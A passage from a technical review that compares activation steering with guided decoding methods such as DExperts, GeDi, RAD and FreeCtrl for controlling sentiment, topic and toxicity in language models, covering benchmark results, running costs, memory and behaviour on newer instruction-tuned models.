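| Activation addition | 0.424 | 24.9 | 0.455 | 3.7 |
| GCAV-Input | 0.501 | 16.7 | 0.469 | 4.4 |
| GCAV-Output | 0.557 | 5.1 | 0.483 | 4.0 |

With 1,000 reviews per method, a difference of up to about 4 points could easily be due to chance, and all five scores on the base model fall within that range. Arithmetic nominally has the best score, but its perplexity of 45 is more than ten times that of most other methods. As in the toxicity test, the formula probably causes the high perplexity, not the method itself. The perplexity scores also include the opening of the review, which is the same for every method, so the perplexities of the continuations alone probably differ even more.

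The differences on the chat model are larger. GCAV-Output beats arithmetic by 7 points and activation addition by 13, with lower perplexity than either. This is activation steering's best result against guided decoding on sentiment. But GCAV-Output is only 3 points ahead of prompting, and prompting has the lowest perplexity in the table.

Zhang and colleagues give no score for the uncontrolled models, so the table doesn't show how much each method improved control. Turner and colleagues measured success rates of 42% for plain LLaMA-3 and 45% for plain OPT with the same classifier. These are only a rough guide because the models and sampling settings differ. If plain Llama 2 behaves similarly, activation addition may have had no effect on the chat model, and even GCAV-Output gained only 10 to 15 points.

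Cheng and Amo Alonso also found that activation addition was weaker than LiSeCo, a method that adapts to the text. They tested Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B with 500 prompts per model, half of which led to negative text without control. LiSeCo reduced negativity about as well as Linear AcT, and better than activation addition or instructions to the chat versions of the models. It also kept perplexity close to that of the uncontrolled model. The classifier that scored the outputs had also labelled the training data for LiSeCo's probes, which favours LiSeCo. The experiment shows that activation addition is a weak representative of steering, but not whether LiSeCo would beat DExperts or RECT, because the competitors were all steering methods or prompts.

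### FreeCtrl: topic control through feed-forward layers

The most detailed topic comparison that includes a method acting on activations comes from Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *FreeCtrl*. Their method builds on the fact that the output of a feed-forward layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = Σᵢ mᵢ · vᵢ

The vectors vᵢ are rows of the layer's weight matrix, and the model computes the weights mᵢ from the text. GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 of these vectors, 4,096 in each of its 24 layers. Feng and colleagues raised the weight of one vector at a time and recorded which words became more likely. At high weights, each vector promoted a stable set of words whatever the prompt. One vector in layer 21, for example, promoted "champion".

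To steer towards sports, FreeCtrl starts from a list of sports words and finds the vectors that promote them most. Raising the coefficient of a vector vᵢ by ω adds ω · vᵢ to the residual stream, so this is a form of activation steering whose directions come from the model's weights instead of contrasting texts. FreeCtrl also resembles guided decoding in that it adjusts its steering after each token. It compares the embeddings of the words so far with those of the listed words, steers harder the further the text falls short of a threshold, and stops steering once the text reaches it.

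Feng and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium to continue 35 neutral openings, five times for each attribute. The cells give the percentage of texts that automatic classifiers judged to have the attribute:

| Method | Negative | Positive | Politics | Sports | Business | Technology | Topic average | Non-toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 97.2 | 62.7 | 74.9 | 46.5 | 62.4 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 93.2 | 63.2 |
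| GeDi | 96.6 | 80.2 | 84.3 | 92.6 | 87.1 | 99.2 | 90.8 | 95.4 | 134.1 |
| Mix&Match | 99.2 | 63.3 | 79.5 | 57.4 | 69.6 | 99.3 | 75.6 | 96.9 | 65.2 |
| Contrastive Prefix | 88.4 | 90.6 | 74.5 | 85.3 | 93.5 | 93.6 | 86.7 | 93.8 | 37.7 |
| Discrete | 99.1 | 85.9 | 84.5 | 95.0 | 84.6 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 90.1 | 46.2 |
| PriorControl | 99.9 | 94.3 | 95.5 | 99.3 | 90.2 | 98.7 | 95.9 | 90.7 | 54.3 |
| FreeCtrl | 99.9 | 95.4 | 93.7 | 96.1 | 96.5 | 99.6 | 96.5 | 97.3 | 27.2 |

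PPLM, GeDi and Mix&Match rely on classifiers or other scoring models. Contrastive Prefix, Discrete and PriorControl are trained on labelled text and control the model through learned prefixes or a compressed representation of the attributes. FreeCtrl has the highest topic average and the lowest perplexity without such training.

But FreeCtrl also filters its results. It discards every finished text that still falls short of the threshold, and the classifiers score only the rest. Feng and colleagues measured the effect of removing parts of the method on topic control:

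| Version of FreeCtrl | Topic average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.5 | 28.9 |
| No final filter | 92.1 | 26.4 |
| Fixed weight of 1.5 | 93.4 | 39.9 |
| Fixed weight of 0.5 | 81.0 | 15.7 |
| Random scores instead of monitoring | 88.0 | 31.1 |

Without the filter, FreeCtrl's share of off-topic texts rises from 3.5% to 7.9%. It then falls behind PriorControl and leads GeDi by only 1.3 points, a gap that could be due to chance with about 700 texts per method. Selection can make a large difference, as it did for PPLM, so a fairer test would filter every method's output. GeDi, for example, already computes class scores that could be used to reject finished texts.

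The filter probably matters for sentiment too. FreeCtrl's average there is only 0.6 points above PriorControl's, while filtering added 4.4 points for topics.

FreeCtrl's perplexity is even lower without the filter, so the filter doesn't explain its advantage in fluency. Repetition might explain some of it, since FreeCtrl used fewer distinct words than PriorControl. Human raters also gave PriorControl a slightly higher score for text quality, 4.2 against 4.1 out of 5. However, when Feng and colleagues raised FreeCtrl's temperature, its text became more varied than PriorControl's and still had lower perplexity, at 39 against 54, with little change in topic accuracy.

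In FreeCtrl, adjusting the strength at each token worked better than using a fixed weight. A fixed weight of 0.5 was too weak to keep texts on topic, while 1.5 raised perplexity by more than a third and still gave worse control than the full method. This supports the earlier distinction between methods that reassess the text and those that apply a constant shift, so FreeCtrl's results aren't evidence for fixed vectors like those of activation addition, ITI or CAA.

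### Activation addition's topic tests

Turner and colleagues tested topic control mainly with weddings. They subtracted the activations for a blank prompt from those for "weddings" and added the difference to GPT-2 XL's activations. When they added it at the best layer, over 90% of completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering.

This is a large effect, but the measure is lenient. A text counts if it contains a single word such as "bride" or "married", and one that just repeats "wedding" counts as much as a coherent story about one. In one of the paper's examples, produced with a longer pair of prompts, the narrator tells a friend, "I'm going to talk about the wedding in this episode of Wedding Season", which might not satisfy someone who wanted a story about a wedding.

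Another experiment is less affected by this problem because the model doesn't generate any text. Turner and colleagues took 300,000 web documents, half of them about weddings, and measured how well GPT-2 XL predicted their sentences with and without the vector. Steering improved its predictions of sentences about weddings and barely affected how well it predicted unrelated ones. The vector therefore makes real text about weddings more likely, not just the word "wedding".

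Activation steering was much less effective on a wider range of topics. Turner and colleagues generated 100 completions for each topic from a generic prompt, using a one-token steering prompt and a control strength of 2. GPT-3.5 judged whether each text was about the topic. The share of on-topic texts rose by 5 to 20 percentage points for every topic except "art". With only 100 completions per condition, a gain of 5 points could easily be due to chance. A higher control strength might have worked better but reduced fluency.

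None of these tests included a guided decoding method. GCAV's topic results are even harder to compare, because Zhang and colleagues present them only as examples. When steered towards sports, Llama 2 Chat sensibly responds to a request to introduce a building by describing a stadium. When asked how to make a bomb, it still refuses, but it brings sports in where the topic doesn't belong, warning against bombs and "any other dangerous sports equipment".

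No published test appears to compare activation addition, ITI or CAA with guided decoding on topic control under matched conditions. One reason is that researchers working on the two approaches use different tests. Zhong and colleagues tested Air-Decoding with the short PPLM openings and the topics of AG News, and trained it on articles that were not used to train the scoring classifier. Steering researchers more often compare steering vectors with each other or with prompts. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), for example, steers sentiment and sports in diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Its baselines are other steering methods and, for two of the four models, a prompt.

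*A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) could be a model for a better test because it evaluates PPLM, GeDi and a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on both sentiment and topic. A test of steering would also need a good vector. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), a refined vector scored 75% to 151% higher than the plain mean difference at bringing concepts into a model's answers, but prompting scored even higher.

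### Controlling several attributes at once

Zhang and colleagues steered Llama 2 Chat towards text that was positive, formal and about sports, gradually increasing the strength of the sports vector while keeping the other two fixed. With GCAV, the texts became more sports-related, and sentiment and formality stayed stable or improved slightly. With activation addition, the sports score barely changed, while formality and sentiment shifted considerably.

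The likely cause is that the vectors overlap. Suppose the vectors for sports and positive sentiment both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5. Adding each with a strength of 2 moves the activation along the sentiment vector by only

2 + 2 × (−0.5) = 1

The sports and sentiment vectors each cancel half of the other's effect. To move the activation by 2 along both vectors, each would need a strength of 4. GCAV accounts for such overlaps by calculating all the strengths together, whereas activation addition uses strengths set by the user. Zhang and colleagues suggest this kind of interaction as the explanation, but the test covers only one combination on one model.

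Newer research on other attributes supports this explanation. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) combines vectors for output language, conciseness and compliance with harmful requests, and finds that the vectors work together better when they are closer to perpendicular. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) adds trained gates that adjust each vector's strength to the context, which preserved more of the models' general knowledge than constant strengths did.

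Guided decoding has the same problem. Feng and colleagues also had each method control sentiment, topic and toxicity together. The cells compare average success when a method controlled one attribute with its success when it controlled all three:

| Method | Sentiment: alone | Sentiment: combined | Topic: alone | Topic: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 80.0 | 64.7 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| GeDi | 88.4 | 76.1 | 90.8 | 73.8 |
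| PriorControl | 97.1 | 88.0 | 95.9 | 87.4 |
| FreeCtrl | 97.7 | 95.7 | 96.5 | 89.7 |

GeDi loses 12 points on sentiment and 17 on topic. FreeCtrl loses only 2 and 7, although its final filter again helps. At each token, FreeCtrl steers towards only the attribute that needs the most correction, which avoids adding competing vectors.

SF-GEN combines attributes by applying the strictest of their probability limits to each token. Cao and colleagues tested it on 500 prompts that tended to produce identity attacks, threats and sexual content. Controlling threats alone lowered the average maximum threat score from 0.48 to 0.18, and controlling all three attributes lowered it to 0.13. Controlling all three also lowered the other two scores about as much as controlling each separately. However, controlling threats and sexual content together, without identity attacks, reduced both less than controlling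 each separately.

Attributes interact partly because they are correlated in language. Han and colleagues found that their sentiment and toxicity controls influenced each other, and pointed out that negative text is more likely to be toxic. A method that makes text more positive should therefore also make it less toxic, even if its internal directions for the two attributes are completely separate. GCAV's slight improvement in formality in Zhang and colleagues' test may have a similar explanation, since the answers moved from casual film reviews to discussions of sport.

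## What does each approach cost to set up and run?

The cost of running a method depends mainly on how much computation it adds per token. A transformer's forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token. If its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, adding a steering vector at one layer takes 4,096 additions, or about one for every four million operations the model already performs. Running DExperts on the same model, with two experts each as large as the base model, adds about 32 billion operations per token and triples the total.

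Steering adds noticeable overhead in practice, although it adds almost none by this count. The overhead is usually much smaller than that of guided decoding with large experts.

### Measured and calculated running costs

Li, Jiang and colleagues timed 20-token continuations of 100 prompts with GPT-2 Large on a single graphics card. The uncontrolled model took 6.1 seconds, DeStein 7.0, Toxification Reversal 10.6 and DExperts 21.2. Han and colleagues also measured decoding times relative to a base model, while Deng and Raffel calculated the number of operations without timing anything. The table gives each result as a multiple of the uncontrolled model's cost:

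| Method | Timed by Li, Jiang and colleagues | Timed by Han and colleagues | Calculated by Deng and Raffel |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeStein | 1.14 | – | – |
| LM-Steer | – | 1.24 | – |
| Toxification Reversal | 1.73 | – | – |
| DExperts | 3.46 | 1.98 | 3.0 |
| GeDi | – | 2.94 | 1.9 |
| RAD, 20 candidates | – | – | 3.4 |
| PPLM | – | 270 | 4.0 |

The two timings for DExperts differ because the experts had different sizes. Li, Jiang and colleagues list three models of 774 million parameters each, which should triple the cost. Han and colleagues list 355 million parameters, the size of GPT-2 Medium. Two experts of that size would give

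(774 + 2 × 355) / 774 ≈ 1.9

which is close to the measured 1.98. GeDi's guide also has 355 million parameters and runs twice per token, so its 2.94 looks too high. But Han and colleagues list GeDi's base model as having 1.5 billion parameters in their toxicity results. If they timed that version against GPT-2 Large, the same calculation gives about 2.9.

Deng and Raffel count two forward passes and one backward pass for PPLM, and a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Their count assumes one gradient update per token, but PPLM makes three to ten. Ten updates would take roughly 30 times as much compute as plain generation, so the measured figure of 270 times must include other inefficiencies, perhaps because the program processed fewer texts in parallel.

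Steering also takes longer than the arithmetic predicts. DeStein adds 46,080 numbers per token across all the attention heads, about 0.003% of GPT-2 Large's arithmetic, yet it takes 14% longer. LM-Steer's matrix adds about 0.2% and takes 24% longer. This is probably because a graphics processor takes a fixed time to start each operation. DeStein adds at least one operation in each of 36 layers. If the program handled the prompts one at a time, one added operation per layer makes 72,000 for 2,000 tokens. The extra 0.88 seconds then comes to 12 microseconds per added operation, which is a plausible start-up time for an operation that does almost no work.

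A developer could probably remove most of DeStein's overhead. Its shift is constant, and GPT-2 already adds a constant vector after multiplying the heads' outputs by a matrix. Folding the shift into that vector would make the steered model as fast as the original, but the model would then steer every text it processes. A service that steers only some users' texts would need a second copy of the model or would have to add the shift separately.

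Toxification Reversal computes its shift during generation, which takes extra passes through the model, as in guided decoding. So it needs more compute than DeStein, although both steer activations.

### Why did the 2026 replication of DExperts take ten times as long?

Surana and colleagues replicated DExperts with GPT-2 Small and two experts of the same size. The average time to generate a 20-token continuation rose from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds, which they attribute to running three models, combining their logits and accessing more memory. But running three models of equal size should only triple the time, and combining logits takes little compute, so most of the slowdown probably comes from the implementation rather than from DExperts itself. For example, a program that reprocesses the whole text for each new token is much slower than one that stores the earlier keys and values.

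On ToxiGen, the dataset of implicit hate speech, the average rose further, to 3.2 seconds. The ToxiGen continuations could be 30 tokens long instead of 20, which alone would raise the average from 2.0 seconds to 3.0, and longer prompts could account for the rest. Surana and colleagues call the increase a "double penalty" and suggest that DExperts spends longer looking for safe continuations when a prompt is difficult, but DExperts does not search. It performs the same computation for every token, regardless of the text.

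### How the overhead shrinks with a larger base model

RAD runs a small reward model on each of k candidate tokens, so its relative overhead is approximately

k × (parameters of the reward model) / (parameters of the base model)

Deng and Raffel's reward model, GPT-2 Small, needs 0.17 billion operations per candidate, or 3.4 billion for 20 candidates. That is more than twice what GPT-2 Large needs for a token, but very little next to the 129 billion of LLaMA 65B. Their operation counts give these overheads:

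| Base model | RAD, k = 20 | RAD, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 240% | 600% |
| LLaMA 7B | 26% | 66% |
| LLaMA 13B | 14% | 34% |
| LLaMA 33B | 5% | 13% |
| LLaMA 65B | 3% | 7% |

A larger base model does not seem to require a larger reward model. At the same control strength, RAD reduced toxicity almost as much on LLaMA 65B as on LLaMA 7B.

Deng and Raffel also calculate an overhead of 2% for DExperts on LLaMA 65B, but this assumes experts the size of GPT-2 Large. DExperts subtracts logits token by token, so the experts need the same vocabulary as the base model, and GPT-2's differs from LLaMA's. With LLaMA 7B for both experts, the overhead would be 20%. RAD doesn't need a shared vocabulary because its reward model takes text as input and returns one score, although a different tokeniser may make that score less accurate.

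Operation counts are again only a rough guide to time. Saglam and Kalogerias measured an average of 0.6 seconds per prompt for RAD on GPT-2 Large, 1.0 on Llama 3.1-8B and 1.2 on Gemma 2-2B. The smaller Gemma model took longer than Llama, so size alone does not determine speed. Times for the uncontrolled models are needed to calculate RAD's overhead.

The delay a method adds can also depend on whether its extra computation runs at the same time as the base model. DExperts' three models all read the same text, so a service with enough hardware can run them simultaneously. RAD's reward model can only run after the base model has produced its candidates.

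### Steering with gradients or repeated trials

Some steering methods compute a new direction for each text. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes K-Steering, which trains a small neural network to recognise several attributes from a model's activations. During generation, K-Steering uses that network's gradient to shift the activations towards the wanted attributes and away from the unwanted ones. Oozeer and colleagues tested it on conversational tones and debating styles.

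K-Steering adds little computation to running a language model, although it is described in its paper as needing several orders of magnitude more than CAA, which adds one fixed vector. Its classifier has two hidden layers of 256 units. For activations of 4,096 numbers and six attributes, the classifier has about 1.1 million weights, and one forward and one backward pass take about 4.5 million operations. That is roughly a thousand times as many as adding a vector takes, but only 0.03% of the number needed to run an 8-billion-parameter model. PPLM needs much more computation because its gradient passes back through the language model, whereas K-Steering's passes only through the small classifier.

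The computation grows in proportion to the number of gradient steps and layers. Ten steps at each of 32 layers would bring it to about 9% of the model's operations. The slowdown would probably be larger than 9%, because each step has to wait for the previous one.

TIDE, Saglam and Kalogerias's method, estimates a gradient by trial and error, so it doesn't need one from any network. On Llama 3.1-8B, each round generates one continuation from the current prompt embeddings and 16 from slightly altered copies. Prompts take 3.15 rounds on average, or about 54 trial continuations each. Because the software runs each round's trials in parallel, the average time is 9 seconds, compared with 1 second for RAD. The median is only 3.3 seconds, because a small number of prompts need many rounds and raise the average. For a service whose hardware is already busy, the 54 continuations matter more than the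 9 seconds, since there is little spare capacity to run them in parallel.

Each trial also needs a toxicity score. Surana and colleagues report that free use of the Perspective API is limited to one request per second, so 54 scores would take almost a minute. Running a scorer on the same machine would avoid this delay.

### Labelled data and training

Guided decoding usually takes more preparation than steering because someone has to train the guide. Deng and Raffel trained RAD's toxicity model for five passes over two million labelled comments. If a comment averages 50 tokens, that takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. DeStein selects its pairs from 10,000 generated texts, and generating them takes less than 1% as many operations. Scoring those texts may take longer than generating them, because the free Perspective limit makes scoring take nearly three hours.

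Only some of this text goes into the steering vector. Li, Jiang and colleagues found that 20 pairs were enough for GPT-2 Large and that 40 or 60 did not help. With only five pairs, DeStein still reduced toxicity, but by much less. Larger models rarely produced toxic text unprompted, so Li, Jiang and colleagues had to start them off with 1,000 toxic sentences from an existing dataset.

LM-Steer can also learn from very little data. Han and colleagues greatly reduced toxicity with as few as 30 training examples, but they needed more than 3,000 for a good balance between low toxicity and fluency.

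| Method | Labelled text | What the developer trains | Use with another base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeStein | 20 pairs, selected from 10,000 scored texts | Linear probes | Needs new vectors |
| LM-Steer | 30 examples or more | A matrix of 1.6 million numbers | Partly works after conversion |
| DExperts | About 650 toxic comments or more | Two language models | Needs the same vocabulary |
| RAD | Two million comments | One small reward model | Works, but best within one family |

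A guide is easier to reuse than a steering vector, because a steering vector is a direction in one particular model. LM-Steer is a partial exception, since its steering matrix can be adapted to other models. Han and colleagues trained a matrix A on GPT-2 Large, then fitted a linear map H from another model's word embeddings to those of GPT-2 Large and used HᵀAH to steer the other model. This reduced toxicity in models ranging in size from GPT-2 Small to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J without further training, though only part of the original effect carried over.

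Adapting a method from either family to a new model can still take engineering work. Saglam and Kalogerias ran DeStein, Toxification Reversal, GeDi and DExperts only on GPT-2, because the available versions depended on parts specific to that model. For Llama, Qwen and Gemma, they used only RAD and SASA as baselines.

### Searching for the layer and strength

Finding good settings is often the largest part of setting up steering. For both K-Steering and CAA, Oozeer and colleagues tried 12 strengths for each combination of attributes, generated 20 texts at each strength, and had GPT-4o-mini rate their coherence. They kept the largest strength that still produced coherent text. This takes 240 texts per combination, or almost 10,000 texts for the 41 combinations that six tones make when used singly or in groups of two or three. The researchers computed each CAA vector from only 100 contrasting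 pairs.

The search also has to cover different layers, because a strength that works at one can fail at another. In one test on Llama-3.2-3B, K-Steering's best strength rose from 0.7 at layer 4 to 4.5 at layer 14 and 25 at layer 27. Searching over the number of gradient steps as well took so much compute that Oozeer and colleagues could test only a few combinations of attributes.

Developers tuning RAD choose only a strength and a number of candidates, not a layer, and can change either setting without retraining. This makes tuning simpler, but they still have to generate and score texts to see the trade-off between control and fluency. TIDE needs no training, but Saglam and Kalogerias searched a grid of 126 settings on GPT-2 and then a rescaled grid for each of the other models.

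### Memory

A steering vector takes almost no memory. DeStein stores one number for each dimension of every attention head, which comes to 180 kilobytes for GPT-2 Large and 800 kilobytes for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. By contrast, two experts for an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 32 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Surana and colleagues ran into memory limits even with three copies of GPT-2 Small and had to choose their batch sizes carefully.

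RAD's reward model is small, but it stores keys and values for the text so far. If the program keeps a separate copy for each candidate, a 50-token text with 20 candidates needs about 37 megabytes. Generating 100 such texts at once would need about 3.7 gigabytes, and longer texts would need more. Deng and Raffel note that this memory use reduces the number of tokens RAD can generate per second.

### What access does each approach need?

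Activation steering requires access to the model's internal computation, so a developer needs the weights or a provider willing to apply the steering vector. LM-Steer changes only the end of the model, but it still needs the output embeddings. Han and colleagues point out that it can't work through an interface that hides them. TIDE requires an interface that accepts altered input embeddings, but it never reads activations or logits.

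Guided decoding needs next-token probabilities. DExperts and GeDi adjust them for the whole vocabulary, while RAD needs only those of the most likely tokens. In 2025, Oozeer and colleagues could read at most 20 token probabilities at a time through OpenAI's interface, which is as many as RAD uses in its smaller setting. RAD could therefore, in principle, control a model whose weights are secret, but the program would have to request one token at a time, so a 200-token answer would take 200 requests.

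Developers who have the weights can use either family, but their software may support one better than the other. Saglam and Kalogerias ran TIDE on vLLM, a fast system for serving language models, because TIDE changes only the input. They ran DeStein, DExperts, GeDi and Toxification Reversal through a general-purpose library. Moving these methods to a fast serving system would take extra work, and developers who skip it could lose more speed from the slower software than from the control method.

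### When is each approach cheaper?

For a base model of about a billion parameters, fixed steering clearly takes less compute to run. DeStein and RAD reduce GPT-2 Large's toxicity about equally well, but DeStein adds 14% to the running time, while RAD more than triples the number of operations. With a base model of 65 billion parameters, RAD's calculated overhead falls to 3%, so compute is no longer a strong reason to prefer steering. Methods that need a larger guide for a larger base model, such as DExperts with experts as large as the base model, have a high overhead at any size.

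Steering is attractive for trying many attributes on one model, because each new vector needs little data and almost no storage. A reward model may be better for controlling one attribute across many models, because it needs training only once. Fine-tuning is another option if the attribute and the model both stay fixed for a long time, since Han and colleagues measured no slowdown for it.

Total computation also depends on how many tokens are generated. PREADD, which compares one model's predictions under two prompts, needs no training but roughly doubles the computation per token. On an 8-billion-parameter model, it adds 16 billion operations per token, compared with 3.4 billion for RAD. RAD's savings per token would offset the estimated computation used to train its reward model after about 20 million tokens, or a million continuations of the length most of these benchmarks use.

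## Do the results hold for newer and instruction-tuned models?

Most direct comparisons of steering and guided decoding still use GPT-2, a model from 2019, largely for practical reasons. DExperts and GeDi come with trained guide models that share GPT-2's vocabulary, so anyone who moves to Llama 3 has to train new ones. Staying with GPT-2 also lets researchers compare new results with old ones.

### RAD and SASA on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2

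When Saglam and Kalogerias moved beyond GPT-2, the only older methods they took with them were RAD, which relies on a reward model, and SASA, which relies on the model's own activations. The table gives average maximum toxicity on the "challenging" prompts at temperature 0.1, with perplexity in brackets:

| Model | No control | RAD, β = 50 | RAD, β = 100 | SASA, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.591 (4.1) | 0.209 (5.5) | 0.134 (7.2) | 0.579 (4.2) |
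| Gemma 2-2B | 0.547 (3.4) | 0.206 (4.3) | 0.149 (6.0) | 0.522 (3.5) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.341 (4.3) | 0.174 (5.2) | 0.129 (7.1) | 0.331 (4.3) |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.572 (3.5) | 0.240 (4.5) | 0.167 (6.1) | 0.576 (3.6) |

RAD works almost as well on the four newer models as on GPT-2 Large. At β = 100 it lowers toxicity by 62% to 73%, compared with 77% on GPT-2 Large, and the rise in perplexity is similar. SASA has little effect on any of the four. Raising its strength to 300 on Gemma lowers toxicity to 0.397 at a perplexity of 6.2, while RAD lowers it to about 0.15 at the same perplexity. On Llama, raising SASA's strength to 500 lowers toxicity only to 0.546.

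RAD's success on Qwen3 depends on the low temperature. At temperature 1 and β = 100, it lowered average maximum toxicity by only 18%, compared with 60% on GPT-2 Large. A weaker reward signal on Qwen3's text could explain the difference, but Saglam and Kalogerias did not test this. Qwen3-4B is also the only newer model they ran at temperature 1.

Newer models are not always less toxic than GPT-2. On AttaQ, the set of adversarial questions, Llama 3.1-8B without control produced toxic text for 10% of prompts, compared with 7% for GPT-2 Large and under 2% for Qwen3-4B. RAD at β = 50 reduced Llama's rate to 3% and raised perplexity by 8%.

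### DExperts and LM-Steer on models from 2022 and 2023

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, ran DExperts and LM-Steer on three models of about 7 billion parameters as well as on GPT-2 XL. They generated 25 continuations for each statement in ToxiGen, the dataset of hateful statements, and scored them with Detoxify. These are the expected maximum toxicity scores for statements about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, with perplexity in brackets:

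| Base model | No control | LM-Steer | DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 (17.5) | 0.43 (19.4) | 0.49 (18.1) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.58 (7.5) | 0.46 (11.6) | 0.46 (10.6) |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.77 (16.7) | 0.70 (22.4) | 0.61 (26.7) |
| Falcon-7B | 0.58 (10.7) | 0.40 (28.5) | 0.36 (28.2) |

The better method depends on the model. LM-Steer reduces toxicity more on GPT-2 XL, DExperts reduces it more on OPT and Falcon, and they tie on Llama 2, where DExperts has slightly lower perplexity. On Falcon, both methods multiply perplexity by more than 2.6. Each method has only one result per model, so some of these differences may come from the strength chosen for each method.

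DExperts lowers GPT-2 XL's toxicity by only 9% here, compared with 40% for GPT-2 Large in the original DExperts paper. Much of the difference is probably due to the prompts, since ToxiGen's are hateful statements and the original paper used non-toxic web prompts.

Shao and colleagues' own method rewrites toxic text to remove the toxicity and fine-tunes the model on the result, so it is neither steering nor guided decoding. It brought expected maximum toxicity to about 0.2 on all four models, lower than either alternative. However, they used Detoxify both to help select the rewrites and to score the fine-tuned models. These models also repeated themselves much more. Dist-3, which measures the variety of three-token phrases, fell by about half on most of them.

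### Word counts instead of a discriminator

SWAI, the method in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, adjusts logits without running a second network. It takes its signal from how often each token occurs in labelled texts. If the target is politeness, the score of a token v is

score(v) = [log-odds of v in polite texts − log-odds of v in other texts] / standard error

The standard error keeps rare tokens from getting extreme scores. At each step, the program takes the model's 100 most probable tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores, which multiplies their odds against the other 50 by about 4.5. A token's score is the same in every context, as with a soft blacklist, but whether it gets the bonus depends on the other candidates.

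The tests used two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. For reading level, the model had to rewrite news articles for elementary, intermediate or advanced learners. For politeness, it rewrote requests to be polite, neutral or impolite. GPT-4o judged how often the output matched the target:

| Method | Reading level, 8B | Politeness, 8B | Reading level, 1B | Politeness, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
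| Prompt | 37% | 57% | 29% | 49% |
| GeDi | 39% | 22% | 38% | 16% |
| DExperts | 35% | 69% | 16% | 71% |
| SWAI | 85% | 77% | 71% | 79% |

SWAI changed reading level enough for three human raters to recognise the intended level in 78% of elementary, 63% of intermediate and 73% of advanced texts. Shuffling the scores among the tokens reduced accuracy on this task by 28 to 46 points, so the effect depends on the word statistics and not just on the added bias.

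The comparison with guided decoding is less reliable. The accuracies for GeDi and DExperts all correspond to whole numbers of texts out of 77, which suggests a small test set, but SWAI's do not. With 77 texts, DExperts' 8-point deficit on politeness could be due to chance. DExperts also had much lower perplexity than SWAI on the 8B model (16 against 26). Its reading-level scores are weak evidence of how well it controls reading level, because their pattern arises only if all its texts had the same target or the judge gave them all the same label.

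The toxicity test also has an unusual design, because it counts success at writing toxic text on request. SWAI scores 78%, DExperts 77%, GeDi 53% and prompting 50%. The published precision and recall make it possible to work out the probable counts for two of the methods:

| Method | Toxic text when the target was toxic | Harmless text when the target was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
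| SWAI | 40 of 104 | 195 of 196 |

SWAI and prompting performed equally well at preventing toxic text. SWAI's higher accuracy comes from the texts that were supposed to be toxic, and from a test set with fewer such texts.

In the toxicity score table, "you" is the token most strongly associated with toxic text, and the top 50 also include "her", "woman" and "black". Steering away from toxicity with this table would tend to make these words less likely in any context. Similarly, a method can get a better toxicity score from the Perspective API by not mentioning minorities.

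The paper argues that activation steering requires choosing a layer and may harm fluency, but its experiments do not include a steering method.

### Steering works less well after instruction tuning

In the experiment that tested perplexity, Macocco and colleagues also compared ITI, CAA and Linear AcT with prompting and fine-tuning on newer models. They used three sizes of Qwen3 and the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

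In the base models, steering could bring a concept such as "carrot" into the text. But the methods that did this most successfully also reduced fluency and relevance to the prompt the most, partly because the models kept repeating the concept. CAA offered the best balance of the three. Steering was less effective in larger Qwen3 models, and Macocco and colleagues suggest that larger models may have stronger tendencies that are harder to change.

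The steering methods mostly failed in the instruction-tuned models. The target concept appeared barely more often than without steering, and most texts were indistinguishable from unsteered ones. When asked to "Imagine a world", an instruction-tuned model described a world well but ignored the concept. Since chatbots are instruction-tuned, this seriously limits the methods' practical use.

This result may not apply to all steering methods, though, since CAA and GCAV both worked on Llama 2 Chat, which is also instruction-tuned. The difference may come from how carefully the settings were chosen, as Macocco and colleagues recommend searching for the best settings of ITI and Linear AcT. Stronger steering might have brought in more of the concept, but it might also have caused the repetition seen in the base models.

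For toxicity, the order of the methods reversed. Macocco and colleagues found that all three steering methods reduced toxicity more than prompting or fine-tuning did on prompts from TET, a dataset designed to provoke toxic answers. Even the instruction-tuned models usually became at least slightly less toxic. This fits the earlier finding from DExperts that steering away from unwanted text is easier than steering towards a particular kind of text.

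However, the alternatives were fairly weak. Fine-tuning consisted of 30 training steps on a small set of added parameters, with settings chosen for the concept task. The prompts came from a fixed list of ten, including an instruction to write in a thoughtful, respectful and cordial manner. Macocco and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated prompts might do better.

### Prompting as a baseline

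Prompting and fine-tuning were both better than steering at introducing concepts, and the prompts were as simple as "You are an expert of carrots". On AxBench, an earlier benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), prompting and fine-tuning also scored higher than several steering methods, including sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into interpretable features. Macocco and colleagues describe AxBench as combining ratings for the presence of a concept, fluency and following instructions. The toxicity results suggest that this advantage applies only to adding something to a text.

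Repetition also seems to be a general problem with strong steering. Macocco and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, who observed repetition when they used steering vectors to control summaries.

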